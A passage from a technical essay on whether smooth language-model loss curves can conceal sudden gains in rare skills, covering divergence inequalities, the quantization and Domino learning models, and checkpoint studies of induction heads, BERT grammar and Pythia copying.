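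Variation between runs is the right comparison for inferring from a model's final loss whether it has learned the skill. Within a single run, a developer can compare two checkpoints on exactly the same text and easily calculate a difference of 0.000005 nats, but changes on all the other tokens also contribute to that difference. Ajroldi and colleagues measured loss on a validation text (text held back from training) of 838 million tokens, of which about 840 would use a one-in-a-million skill. Anyone who knew which 840 to check would see the average loss on those tokens drop by 5 nats when the model learned the skill.

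An overall fall of 0.01 nats also leaves room for 2,000 skills of this kind to appear between one checkpoint and the next, provided that they help with different tokens. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for computation, a model with a loss of 2 nats would need only about 10% more computation to achieve that fall. Knowing that each new model has only a slightly lower loss than the last therefore does little to rule out sudden gains in rare skills. But the same overall fall could also come from a loss that drops by 0.01 nats on every token, with no jumps in any skill, so only observation of real models can show whether jumps occur.

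The average loss limits hidden gains more tightly for broad skills. A gain of 0.5 nats on a tenth of all tokens multiplies the typical probability of the right token by about 1.65 and lowers the overall loss by 0.05 nats, which would be obvious on any loss curve. General programming is probably a broad skill in this sense. Code made up 30% of the text on which Videau and colleagues trained their models, so if no other group got worse, an overall fall of 0.01 nats would limit the average gain on code to 0.033 nats. This is evidence against a hidden leap in programming as a whole, but not against a leap in exploiting one class of software vulnerability, because the tokens that depend on that skill are a tiny part of the code.

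### From loss to behaviour

People care about what a model does, and loss is only an indirect measure of that. A standard tool for going from one to the other is Pinsker's inequality, which relates the Kullback–Leibler divergence to a measure of difference called total variation distance. Take any set of possible next tokens, such as all the tokens that would begin a correct answer. A model gives this set some probability, and the true distribution of text gives it another. The total variation distance is the largest gap between the two probabilities that any choice of set can produce. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no outcome in common. With the divergence in nats, Pinsker's inequality, as Koolen (2020) writes it in *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound*, is

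total variation ≤ √(divergence / 2)

A group's average divergence is its excess loss, which is at most (L − H)/fₖ. Substituting this into Pinsker's inequality gives a limit on how far the model's predictions can be, on average over the group, from those of a perfect predictor:

average total variation in group *k* ≤ √((L − H) / (2·fₖ))

This also limits how much the model's behaviour on those tokens can still change before its predictions are perfect. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the formula is informative only while the right side is below 1. The right side reaches 1 when fₖ equals half the reducible loss in nats. With a reducible loss of 0.25 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives no information about any group with 12% of the tokens or fewer. The threshold is 11% with the more precise constants for Chinchilla and 8% with the refit. If the true floor is lower, the threshold rises.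 Moving the floor from 1.42 to 1.03 nats, as the newer formula did for Ajroldi and colleagues, adds 19 percentage points.

A different inequality, due to Bretagnolle and Huber, never quite reaches 1. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, recommends it for this reason. It states that total variation is at most √(1 − e^(−divergence)). For a reducible loss of 0.25 nats, the two compare as follows:

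| Share of tokens | Largest possible average excess loss | Pinsker's limit | Bretagnolle–Huber limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 nats | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.5 nats | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 1.25 nats | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 2.5 nats | none | 0.96 |
| 1% | 25 nats | none | just under 1 |

For a group with 1% of the tokens, the Bretagnolle–Huber limit is less than one hundred-billionth below 1. Switching inequalities therefore makes the argument work for moderately common skills at best, and any skill specific to building weapons or breaking into computers is likely to be far rarer.

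The limits are even weaker when comparing two imperfect models, because the distance between their predictions can be as large as the sum of their distances from the truth. If both have a reducible loss of 0.25 nats, Pinsker's inequality alone does not limit how differently they behave on any group with half the tokens or fewer.

If a system always outputs the most probable token, its behaviour can also change abruptly when the probabilities barely move. Suppose the probability of the right token rises from 49.9% to 50.1% and one wrong token has all the remaining probability. The output changes from always wrong to always right, while the loss on that token falls by only 0.004 nats. No limit on loss or total variation, however tight, rules out such a flip, although anyone who inspects the probabilities can anticipate it.

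### A theorem about tasks

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, proved a result that directly connects loss to performance on text classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. They observed that a language model can do this by completing a sentence. If "This movie is" is added to the end of the review, the model should give more probability to "good" after a favourable review and to "boring" after an unfavourable one. A simple classifier then multiplies the probability of each word in the vocabulary by a positive or negative weight, adds up the results, and classifies the review as favourable if the total is positive.

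Their theorem limits the loss of the best such classifier on the task:

task loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε / γ)

- τ (tau) is the task loss that a classifier of this kind would have if it used the true probabilities of the next word, so it measures how well sentence completion suits the task.
- *B* is the largest weight, positive or negative, that this classifier gives to any word. It has to be large when the telling words are improbable, because small differences in probability then have to decide the matter.
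- ε (epsilon) is the language model's reducible loss, L − H.
- γ (gamma) measures how well the training text covers the task. It is the largest number, up to 1, for which every text in the task is at least γ times as common in the training text as it is in the task.

γ is 1 if the training text consists entirely of film reviews like those in the task, and 0.001 if such reviews make up a thousandth of it. Saunshi and colleagues note that in the second case the model's excess loss on the reviews could be 1,000ε, with no excess loss on anything else. This is the same limit as (L − H)/fₖ, with γ in place of the group's share.

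The proof first shows that the extra task loss from using the model's probabilities in place of the true ones is at most the typical difference between the two weighted totals. Second, the squared difference on the task's texts is at most 1/γ times the squared difference on the training text. Third, by Pinsker's inequality, the squared difference on any text is at most 2B² times the model's excess loss there.

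The theorem's guarantee is weak for a model like Chinchilla. On one of the task-loss scales it covers, a classifier that ignores the review and always outputs zero has a loss of 1, so a limit above 1 is useless. In the most favourable case, where τ is 0 and *B* is 1, an ε of 0.25 gives a limit below 1 only if γ is above 0.5, meaning that texts like those in the task make up more than half of the training text. At a γ of 0.001, the limit is about 22. If the telling words together have only a tenth of the probability, *B* has to be about 10, and the limit is above 1 even when γ is 1.

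Actual performance was much better than that. Saunshi and colleagues used the probabilities that a small GPT-2 model assigned to about 30 chosen words, and classified 82.6% of sentences from film reviews correctly. Adding a prompt such as "This movie is" raised accuracy to 85.4%. They suggest that the worst case is unrealistic because a model's errors may be spread evenly over its training text, and they prove a version of the theorem with a less strict measure of coverage. If the model's errors are random and unrelated to the preceding text, this measure is close to 1 no matter how rare the task is.

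That assumption is reasonable for judging film reviews, which relies on the ordinary English found throughout a model's training text. It is least reasonable for a specialised skill the model has not yet learned, because the errors then fall on the texts that require the skill. The overall loss doesn't show which situation a model is in, because the more forgiving measure depends on where that model makes its errors.

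The theorem also guarantees competence, whereas someone worried about a dangerous capability wants a guarantee that it is absent or will not arrive suddenly. The theorem helps with the second only indirectly. When its limit on task loss is close to the best achievable loss, the model is already nearly as good at the task as it can become, so no large jump remains. When the limit is too loose to be informative, the model and its successor could each be anywhere between useless and perfect.

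### The Direct Approach

Barnett returned to the question of what perplexity implies about ability in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023). The paper presents a method for forecasting advanced AI that its publisher, the research group Epoch AI, calls the Direct Approach. Barnett and Besiroglu asked how low the loss must be before a model's writing is so hard to tell from human writing that the model must have the abilities the writing displays. They did not try to bound how fast an ability can grow.

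Their argument starts with a judge who reads a text one token at a time and tries to work out whether a person or a model wrote it. An ideal judge knows the probability of each token under both hypotheses and updates the odds accordingly. When a person wrote the text, each token shifts the logarithm of the odds towards the right answer by an average amount equal to the divergence between the two distributions, which is the reducible loss. Going from even odds to 90% confidence requires a shift of about 2.2 nats. After a small correction for the times when the judge stops at the wrong answer, the average number of tokens is

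tokens needed ≈ 1.76 / (L − H)

With a reducible loss of 0.25 nats, an ideal judge needs about seven tokens. Human judges need many more, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the number of tokens by a constant "slowdown" factor. They estimated this factor by asking members of Epoch's staff, and the estimate runs from about 10 at the 15th percentile to about 290 at the 85th. With a factor of 50, a human expert would need about 350 tokens, the length of a short article.

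A model's *k*-performance is the number of tokens that a given judge needs to tell its output from the real thing. If a chess program's *k*-performance against a grandmaster is 250 moves, most games will end before the grandmaster can tell whether the opponent is another grandmaster, so the program presumably plays about as well as one. Applying the method to language requires guessing how long a text has to be. For a model to write a 10,000-token scientific paper that an expert with a slowdown of 50 could only just identify as machine-written, the reducible loss would have to fall to about 0.009 nats. By the Chinchilla formula, that would take between ten million and three billion times as much computation as Chinchilla used, depending on which fit of the constants is used. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) makes a similar calculation and puts the cost at around 200 years of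 the world's economic output.

Barnett and Besiroglu intend such figures as upper limits on the computation required. They assume that a model whose behaviour is indistinguishable from an expert's is at least as competent as the expert, but they point out that a model can be competent without being indistinguishable from an expert. A Go program can play superbly without playing like a human, and a model can likewise do useful scientific work even if readers can tell within a paragraph that a machine wrote its prose. So if the scaling law holds that far, the method gives a level of loss by which an ability should have appeared, but it doesn't give a level above which the ability must be absent. Their distribution gave some probability to amounts of computation that developers had already used, so they had to adjust it because no transformative AI had yet appeared. They describe the forecast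 as highly speculative, mainly because nobody knows the slowdown factor or the right length of text.

Low average loss does not guarantee competence at rare skills. A skill that helps with one token in a million comes up about once in every hundred papers of 10,000 tokens, so a judge who reads ordinary papers will seldom see a passage that depends on it. A model with a reducible loss of 0.009 nats could still lack the skill completely. If its output is indistinguishable from real text on typical papers, that shows competence only at the skills those papers use. A judge who chose the subject could test the model much better, but then the relevant loss would be the loss on that subject.

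### Unfamiliar prompts and post-training

Every limit so far applies to the text used to measure the loss, or to tasks that such text covers, but people also use models on other text. For example, an AI agent trying to break into a network reads error messages and the output of its own commands, in sequences that may never have occurred in any document. In the theorem of Saunshi and colleagues, a single text that belongs to the task but never occurs in the training text reduces γ to zero, which makes the limit on task loss infinite. Likewise, if a developer has removed a subject from both the training text and the validation text, the subject's share is zero, the simpler limits become infinite, and the overall loss does not restrict the model's predictions about that subject.

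Because the bound depends on the text, a developer can tighten it by measuring the loss on text that consists mostly of, say, working attacks on software. Relevant tokens then make up a large share of the text, so a small fall in the loss limits the average improvement in predicting them. But the developer has to decide beforehand which subjects to watch and obtain suitable text. Even in such text, the tokens that determine whether an attack succeeds may be a small minority.

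Post-training creates a different gap because it changes the model's parameters, so the loss measured at the end of pretraining no longer describes the model that people use. Saunshi and colleagues left this kind of further training to future work. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) addresses it using coverage, which here means the probability that a pretrained model gives to high-quality responses, not the share of a task in the training text. The paper proves that coverage determines whether post-training can succeed. The same is true of methods such as Best-of-N, in which a system generates many responses and keeps the best one. According to the paper, pretraining loss can be a poor predictor of performance on tasks.

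A small fall in average loss can accompany a large gain in capability. Suppose a problem has one correct answer, 1,000 tokens long, and a model produces it once in a million attempts. A system that generates 1,000 responses and can recognise the correct one will solve the problem about 0.1% of the time. If a model with slightly lower loss produces the answer once in a thousand attempts, the same system will solve the problem 63% of the time, and post-training could make the model more reliable still. The answer's log probability has risen by 6.9 nats, which lowers the loss on its 1,000 tokens by an average of only 0.007 nats per token. The overall loss falls by that figure multiplied by the share of the text that such answers make up.

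## Simplified models in which many sudden steps add up to a smooth curve

Averaging explains why a sudden gain in a rare skill barely changes the overall loss, but not why that loss would follow a power law instead of falling in irregular steps. Several simplified models of learning offer an explanation. Researchers chose every skill and its frequency in these models, so they could examine the individual skills as well as the overall loss.

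### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues call the indivisible skills in their theory quanta, after Max Planck's quanta of energy. A quantum might be a fact, such as the capital of France, or a procedure, such as adding two numbers. The theory consists of three hypotheses:

- Predicting text breaks down into a list of quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which ones it has.
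- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first. A larger or longer-trained network simply gets further down the list.
- The use frequencies of the quanta follow a power law.

If we number the quanta from the most used to the least used, the use frequency of quantum *k* is

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where α is positive and ζ(α+1), a value of the Riemann zeta function, makes the frequencies add up to 1. As before, learning a quantum lowers the loss on its tokens from *b* to *a*. A network with the first *n* quanta therefore has a mean loss of *a*, plus (b − a) for the share of tokens whose quantum it still lacks:

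L_n = a + (b − a)·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

For large *n*, an integral approximates the sum, and the integral of k^(−(α+1)) from *n* to infinity is n^(−α)/α. This gives

L_n ≈ a + (b − a)·n^(−α) / (α·ζ(α+1))

The loss floor is *a*, and the reducible loss falls as n^(−α). At α = 0.4, doubling the number of quanta multiplies the reducible loss by 0.76. Both *a* and *b* can differ between quanta. If a network that lacks a quantum can only guess from overall token frequencies, *b* is larger for rarer quanta. The curve is then still close to a power law, with a small logarithmic correction.

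To get a scaling law for model size, Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. The number of quanta learned is then proportional to the number of parameters *N*, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−α). For data, they assume that a network needs a minimum number of examples, τ, to learn a quantum. A data set of *D* examples contains about D·p_k uses of quantum *k*, so the network can learn quanta up to the *n*th, where D·p_n = τ. Therefore *n* grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The exponent for training steps is the same as for data if the time to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k. At α = 0.4, the exponents are 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data.

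At α = 0.4, ζ(1.4) is about 3.11, and the steps, each of size (b − a)·p_k, are:

| Quantum | Fall in mean loss, as a fraction of b − a | Fall if b − a is 5 nats | Share of the remaining reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.32 | 1.6 nats | 32% |
| 100th | 0.00051 | 0.0026 nats | 0.4% |
| 500th | 0.000054 | 0.00027 nats | 0.08% |

Ajroldi and colleagues did small training runs that differed only in random seed. If *b* − *a* is 5 nats, the 100th step is about as large as the standard deviation in loss between those runs, and the 500th is about a tenth of that. After the first few dozen quanta, the steps look like a continuous curve on any ordinary plot.

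The derivation relies on all three hypotheses and on the simplification that each token depends on at most one quantum.

### Multitask sparse parity

Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial problem called multitask sparse parity. The parity of a set of bits is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. Each input had 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 was a 1, and its position showed which of 500 subtasks applied. The other 100, the task bits, were random. Each subtask had its own fixed set of three task bits, and the correct answer was their parity. For example, if a subtask used bits 7, 31 and 90, and these were 1, 0 and 1, the answer was 0.

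The network had to learn from examples which three bits mattered, out of 161,700 possible sets of three. Knowing only two of the three bits doesn't help, because the chance of guessing the parity is still 50%. The frequencies of the subtasks followed the power law with α = 0.4. In a batch of 20,000 examples, about 6,900 belonged to the most common subtask and about one to the rarest.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 units. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks and roughly in order of frequency. The mean loss over all 500 subtasks followed power laws in training steps, network size and amount of data. Each subtask had an approximate threshold for network size, and another for amount of data, below which networks failed to learn it and above which they succeeded.

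The measured exponents did not match the theory precisely. For training steps, the theory predicted 0.29 and the experiment gave about 0.45. One reason is that learning time grew as p_k to the power −0.81 instead of −1, so rare subtasks took less extra time than expected. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism better than it supports the theory's predictions about the speed of learning. It is also weak evidence about language, because the researchers chose a problem on which partial knowledge is worthless, while much of the knowledge that helps predict text is useful even when incomplete.

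### How long a step takes

The quantization model treats learning a quantum as instantaneous. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked out how long it takes in a simplified network. Their network has a built-in function for each skill, which gives the right parity on that skill's subtask and zero on all others. Training only has to adjust the strength R_k with which the network uses each function, from near zero to the correct value *S*. The strength is the product of two parameters, which imitates a network with two layers. With squared error as the loss and a learning rate of η, the strength changes at the rate

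dR_k/dt = 2η·p_k·R_k·(S − R_k)

Growth is slow at first because R_k is small, then fast, then slow again as R_k approaches *S*. The solution is a logistic S-curve:

R_k / S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1)·e^(−2η·p_k·S·t))

Skills that start at the same strength all follow the same curve, with time stretched in proportion to 1/p_k. This lengthens both the wait before a skill appears and its rise. At α = 0.4, the 100th skill takes about 630 times as many steps as the first to appear, and about 630 times as many to rise. If the initial strength is a millionth of *S*, any skill takes about half as long to go from 5% to 95% of full strength as it took to reach 5%.

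"Sudden" in this model therefore means quick compared with the training that came before. All skills rise equally steeply on a logarithmic time axis, but rare skills take more training steps to rise. If a developer saved checkpoints at regular intervals, more of them would fall during a rare skill's rise than during a common one's. Someone who compares only finished models, each trained for ten times as long as the last, could easily miss the rise.

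Nam and colleagues fitted one constant in their formula to an ordinary two-layer network learning a single skill. The formula then predicted when each of five skills would appear in another such network. The real network took longer than predicted to perfect each skill, because the several neurons contributing to it learned at different speeds. The order of learning was also less strict than in the formula. Of ten small networks of the same size, one learned the fourth most common skill but not the third, and another missed the second. Networks that differ only in their random seed can therefore have different rare skills.

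A network with built-in skills doesn't have to discover what to compute, which is the hardest part of learning. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved a theorem about a network that does. In their setting, a two-layer network learns a target function with many components, each depending on a different direction in input space. The weight of component *p* is proportional to p^(−β), with β above 1/2. Early in training, the network's alignment with a direction grows at a rate proportional to the square of its current alignment, so it stays tiny for a long time and then rises quickly. Ren and colleagues proved that the network learns component *p* after a time roughly proportional to p^β, with almost no progress until shortly before then. The total error nevertheless follows a power law in training time, until the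 network is too small to learn more components.

Unlike the simpler models, the proof allows the components to interfere with one another during training. But it relies on random inputs, perpendicular directions, and a class of functions that Ren and colleagues picked because learning them involves a long plateau.

### Skills in sequence

The inverse relation between a skill's frequency and its learning time is plausible for plain gradient descent, where a skill that comes up half as often contributes half as much to the average gradient. Adam, a very widely used optimiser, rescales the updates, which gives rare skills a relative boost. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Adam to train a network on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, and the network made rapid progress on it only after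 finishing the common one. They call this the Domino effect.

The explanation uses a simpler method, SignGD, which moves every parameter by the same fixed amount and uses the data only to choose the direction. At first, the common skill determines the direction for nearly every parameter. Once the network has learned that skill, its influence fades, and the next skill determines the directions and gets full-size updates. The Domino model treats the extreme case, in which each skill is far more common than the next, so the network learns them strictly one at a time. If each skill takes a time *t₀*, the network finishes the *n*th at about *n*·*t₀*, however rare that skill is.

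At α = 0.4, the two theories give very different delays:

| Skill | Learning time relative to the first skill, if proportional to 1/p_k | Learning time relative to the first skill, in the Domino model |
|---|---|---|
| 100th | 630 | 100 |
| 500th | 6,000 | 500 |

In the Domino model, the loss falls with the same exponent, α, for training steps as for parameters. When Liu and colleagues repeated the multitask parity experiment with several versions of Adam, the best-performing versions tended to give exponents between those predicted by the Domino model and the quantization model. Published scaling laws don't settle which model is right either. The quantization model predicts a smaller exponent for data than for parameters, which agrees with the original Chinchilla fit (0.28 for data and 0.34 for parameters). The Domino model predicts equal exponents, which is closer to the refit by Besiroglu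 and colleagues (0.37 for data and 0.34 for parameters).

Liu and colleagues also simulated networks with too few parameters to keep all skills separate. Some skills then got worse as others improved, and a few ended up worse than random guessing. When some skills get worse, the arithmetic limit on how much any one skill can have improved is higher.

### Skills with several parts

Few abilities consist of a single quantum. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics and call a prediction monogenic if it depends on one quantum, as cystic fibrosis depends on one gene, and polygenic if several quanta each improve it. In their theory, the loss on a monogenic token drops once, while the loss on a polygenic token falls in several smaller steps. These steps look gradual if the relevant quanta are far apart on the list and abrupt if they are close together.

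Distinguishing monogenic from polygenic tokens makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, because a token whose loss falls suddenly can be classed as monogenic and one whose loss falls gradually as polygenic. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete. They also suggest that quanta may depend on one another, in which case the order in which they are learned would not depend only on how often they are used.

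Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) developed that suggestion in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. They derived an approximate rule in which the time to learn a quantum is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency, and the difficulty depends on what the network can already do. For example, computing *x*⁸ from scratch is hard, but a network that can already square a number only has to square three times in a row.

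On 64 parity subtasks of equal complexity, Minniti and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time, so frequency strongly influenced the order in which the subtasks were learned but did not fully determine it. The mean loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical subtask.

They also created 32 composite subtasks, each combining a parity specific to that subtask with one shared with the others. The answer is 0 only when both parities are 1. A network that knows only the specific parity can be certain of the answer when that parity is 0 but has to guess when it is 1, so its average loss is half a bit. In the case they highlight, the loss dropped to about half a bit, levelled off, and dropped again when the network learned the shared parity.

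The order in which a network learns related skills also depends on its data. When a composite skill was only slightly more common than the simpler skill it builds on, networks learned the simpler one first. When the composite skill was five times as common, most networks learned it first, by a more direct route. Changing the mixture of training text could therefore make a composite skill appear earlier, even if the mixture still contains the same skills.

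Minniti and colleagues also suggest why use frequencies might follow a power law. A few general routines, such as recognising a noun phrase, are useful almost everywhere. Specialised routines, such as finding a particular kind of error in a program's loop, are far more numerous, but each is rarely needed. If, as routines become more specialised, their number rises and their typical frequency falls at suitably matched rates, the frequencies follow a power law.

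Their most language-like test trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to turn numerals into English number names. From its checkpoints they recovered 13 candidate quanta. Three made nearly all their progress almost immediately, and the other ten did so in separate bursts between about 250 and 1,500 training steps. The recovery method did not require gains to be sudden. They have not tested the approach on ordinary text, where they say complex skills may develop gradually.

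### Gradual parts with the same total

The rival account is that networks have no discrete quanta and that each part of their ability improves gradually, which makes the total smooth. Michaud and colleagues concede that this may be the simpler explanation for language models. They also mention older theories that derive power laws from the geometry of the data, without assuming discrete skills.

Nam and colleagues provide the clearest demonstration that the total cannot decide between the two accounts. They took their solvable network and replaced the product of two parameters with a single one. Each skill's strength then follows

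R_k / S = 1 − e^(−η·p_k·t)

Now every skill improves from the start of training, and fastest at the beginning. A skill takes 57 times as long to go from 5% to 95% of full strength as it took to reach 5%. In the earlier example, going from 5% to 95% took about half as long as reaching 5%. The total loss still has the same scaling exponents for training time, data and parameters.

The reason, in the case of training time, is that the loss on skill *k* depends on time only through the product p_k·t. Call it F(p_k·t), where *F* is any function that falls quickly enough from its starting value to zero. The total loss is the sum of p_k·F(p_k·t) over all skills. When the frequencies follow the power law, approximating this sum by an integral gives

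total loss ≈ constant × t^(−α/(α+1))

The shape of *F* affects only the constant. Researchers who fit a scaling law to a real loss curve estimate the constant from that curve, so they cannot use it to tell whether *F* was abrupt or gentle. Ren and colleagues similarly noticed that one of the exponents they derived for abrupt learning agrees with earlier results for linear models, although the mechanism is different.

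Gradual improvement can look like a series of breakthroughs. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) considers tasks whose losses each follow a smooth power law with its own floor, height and exponent. If a task counts as solved once its loss falls below a threshold, each task is solved at a definite scale, even though no part of the network changed suddenly. The order in which tasks are solved depends on the threshold and all three constants, so a task solved late is not necessarily rare.

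The parity experiments and the theorem of Ren and colleagues show that sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve, but not that every smooth curve is made of sudden steps.

### Rare skills come late and leave small marks

In the quantization model, how often a skill is used determines both when the network learns it and how much the loss then falls. The network takes ten times as many steps to learn a skill used a tenth as often, and learning it lowers the mean loss by a tenth as much. The network therefore learns rare skills, probably including those specific to weapons and hacking, when the loss curve is smoothest and gives the least warning of them.

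Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting a capability by estimating how often the skill would help to predict the training text. Suppose a network needed a billion tokens of training to learn a skill used once in 10,000 tokens. If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, it would need 100 billion to learn a skill used once in a million. With the exponent of −0.81 from the parity experiment, it would need about 42 billion. In the Domino model with α = 0.4, it would need about 27 billion, because the rarer skill is about 27 times further down the list of skills. A missing prerequisite could delay the skill beyond any of these figures. The developer would also need to count how often the skill is used in the text, which is much harder for planning a cyberattack than for a parity subtask with a labelled bit.

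The theory also lets us estimate how many new skills accompany a modest fall in loss. If α is about 0.076, the exponent Kaplan and colleagues found for parameters, a network with ten times as many parameters has ten times as many quanta but only 16% less reducible loss.

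## Training experiments that follow one chosen skill

The loss curve cannot show how a particular skill develops, so researchers pick a skill and test for it at many checkpoints of a training run. In most of these experiments, the skill appeared abruptly. It is harder to tell whether the network had been making progress before then, because that progress may not show up in the test results or the loss.

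### Induction heads

In a transformer, components called attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns a weight to every token it can draw on and copies information from each in proportion to its weight. These weights are the head's attention pattern.

An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the same text. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the latest token is "Mrs" again. A head in an earlier layer has already marked each token with the token before it, so "Dursley" is marked as preceded by "Mrs". The induction head, in a later layer, matches the current "Mrs" to that mark, attends to "Dursley" and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

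*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. It measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, which was 1–2% of training for the large models.

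Gwern, arguing against Christiano, cited this change as nearly invisible in the loss. It does leave a small bump, where the loss falls more steeply than it did just before, because better use of context helps with a large share of all tokens. Narrower skills can have a much smaller effect on the loss. Olsson and colleagues remark that the emergence of arithmetic "would be microscopic on the loss curve".

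Some predictions got worse during the same window, even as the models improved in general. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier in the text. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Such regressions loosen the arithmetic limit on hidden gains, because they offset improvements in the average loss.

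In small models, there is good evidence that induction heads caused the improvement. One-layer models cannot combine heads from two layers, as induction heads normally require, and they acquired little in-context learning until Olsson and colleagues modified the architecture so that one layer was enough. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all their in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is that induction heads formed at about the same time as in-context learning improved, based on only 15 checkpoints.

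The timing also depends on training settings. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a minimal version of the task, the time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that models trained on smaller batches form induction heads later if training is measured in steps, but earlier if it is measured in tokens.

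### Grammar in masked language models

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a masked language model, with three random seeds. BERT predicts hidden words from the text on both sides rather than the next token, but its loss, like next-token loss, is an average over many predictions. In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps.

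Two changes took place during the drop. First, some attention heads began to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. Then the model improved on a test of sentence pairs like "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself", where it must give the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Both changes remained abrupt when Chen and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with continuous measures, so the scoring rule did not cause the abruptness.

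Chen and colleagues tested whether the first change caused the second by adding a term to the training objective that penalised attention to grammatically related words in some runs and rewarded it in others. Guessing would score 50% on the grammar test.

| Attention to related words | Training steps | Loss on hidden words | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 100,000 | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalised | 100,000 | 2.02 | 67% |
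| Penalised | 300,000 | 1.76 | 62% |
| Rewarded | 100,000 | 2.39 | 74% |

The penalty prevented the sudden improvement in grammar. The table also shows that models with equal loss need not have equal skill. After 300,000 steps, the penalised models had almost exactly the same loss as the ordinary models after 100,000, but scored 12 points lower on grammar. The rewarded models matched the ordinary ones on grammar despite a much higher loss. All the models had the same architecture and training text, and differed only in the extra term. With three seeds the 12-point gap is imprecise (the standard error on the 62% is 5 points), and no developer trains with such a penalty.

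The penalised models also provide a small example of sudden changes during a smooth decline in loss. After an early drop, their loss fell gradually while their ability to predict a hidden word from a passage of fixed length improved in a series of jumps, first for long passages and then for shorter ones. In the ordinary models the jumps seemed to happen at the same time, but Chen and colleagues had saved too few checkpoints at that stage to be sure.

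### Copying in the Pythia models

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on ordinary next-token models. It examined Pythia, a family of openly released language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size. Each run has 154 saved checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart.

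In the main task, the prompt contains a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, and the model has to supply the missing one. The skill counted as present from the first checkpoint at which the right token was the most probable. All ten seeds reached that point at 160 million and 410 million parameters, though at widely different times, while some seeds at the smaller sizes never did. Larger models reached it earlier on average.

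The probability of the right token also rose abruptly. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), an account of the same work for general readers, describes a 410-million-parameter model in which this probability stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 within a very short interval. It also reports that models of the same size reached similar training losses regardless of seed, but their skills varied greatly.

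Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had the skill with the one just before it to find out what had changed. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded every head's attention pattern. Then they ran the prompt through the earlier checkpoint, forcing one head at a time to use its pattern from the later one, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right token. When they forced the top 16 heads together, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the later one's performance. In the copying task, much of the performance came from two heads, one attending to the previous token and the other to the number that should come next. Together, these two heads resemble the induction circuit.

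The earlier checkpoint therefore had nearly everything else the skill required. A test of its answers would have shown no ability, although a few changes in attention were enough to produce it.

Three other tasks gave similar results: repeating a word from earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people a sentence refers to. Baherwani and colleagues attribute the abruptness to the difficulty of finding the right attention pattern. They supported this with experiments on artificial tasks where they knew the correct pattern. Longer inputs extended the period without progress, and on the longest inputs the networks learned nothing in 10,000 steps. When they biased attention towards the correct positions, learning began almost at once. More attention heads also helped, which may be why larger language models acquire such skills sooner.

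However, this sharp rise appears on a single prompt. Baherwani and colleagues found that different prompts testing the same skill became solvable at different times, even though the attention heads important for each overlapped far more than chance would predict. Average performance over many prompts would therefore rise more gradually than performance on any one of them. The researchers suggest that a model may learn how to copy in one step, but learn when to copy separately for different kinds of text.

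The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which is about 2 billion tokens of training at about 2 million tokens per step. The rise was sudden in the sense that it took at most a small part of the run, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show whether it took 10 steps or 900.

### Two-peaked outcomes across random seeds

If skills arrive at random times, models of the same size trained for the same length of time should split into those that have a skill and those that lack it. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in several settings.

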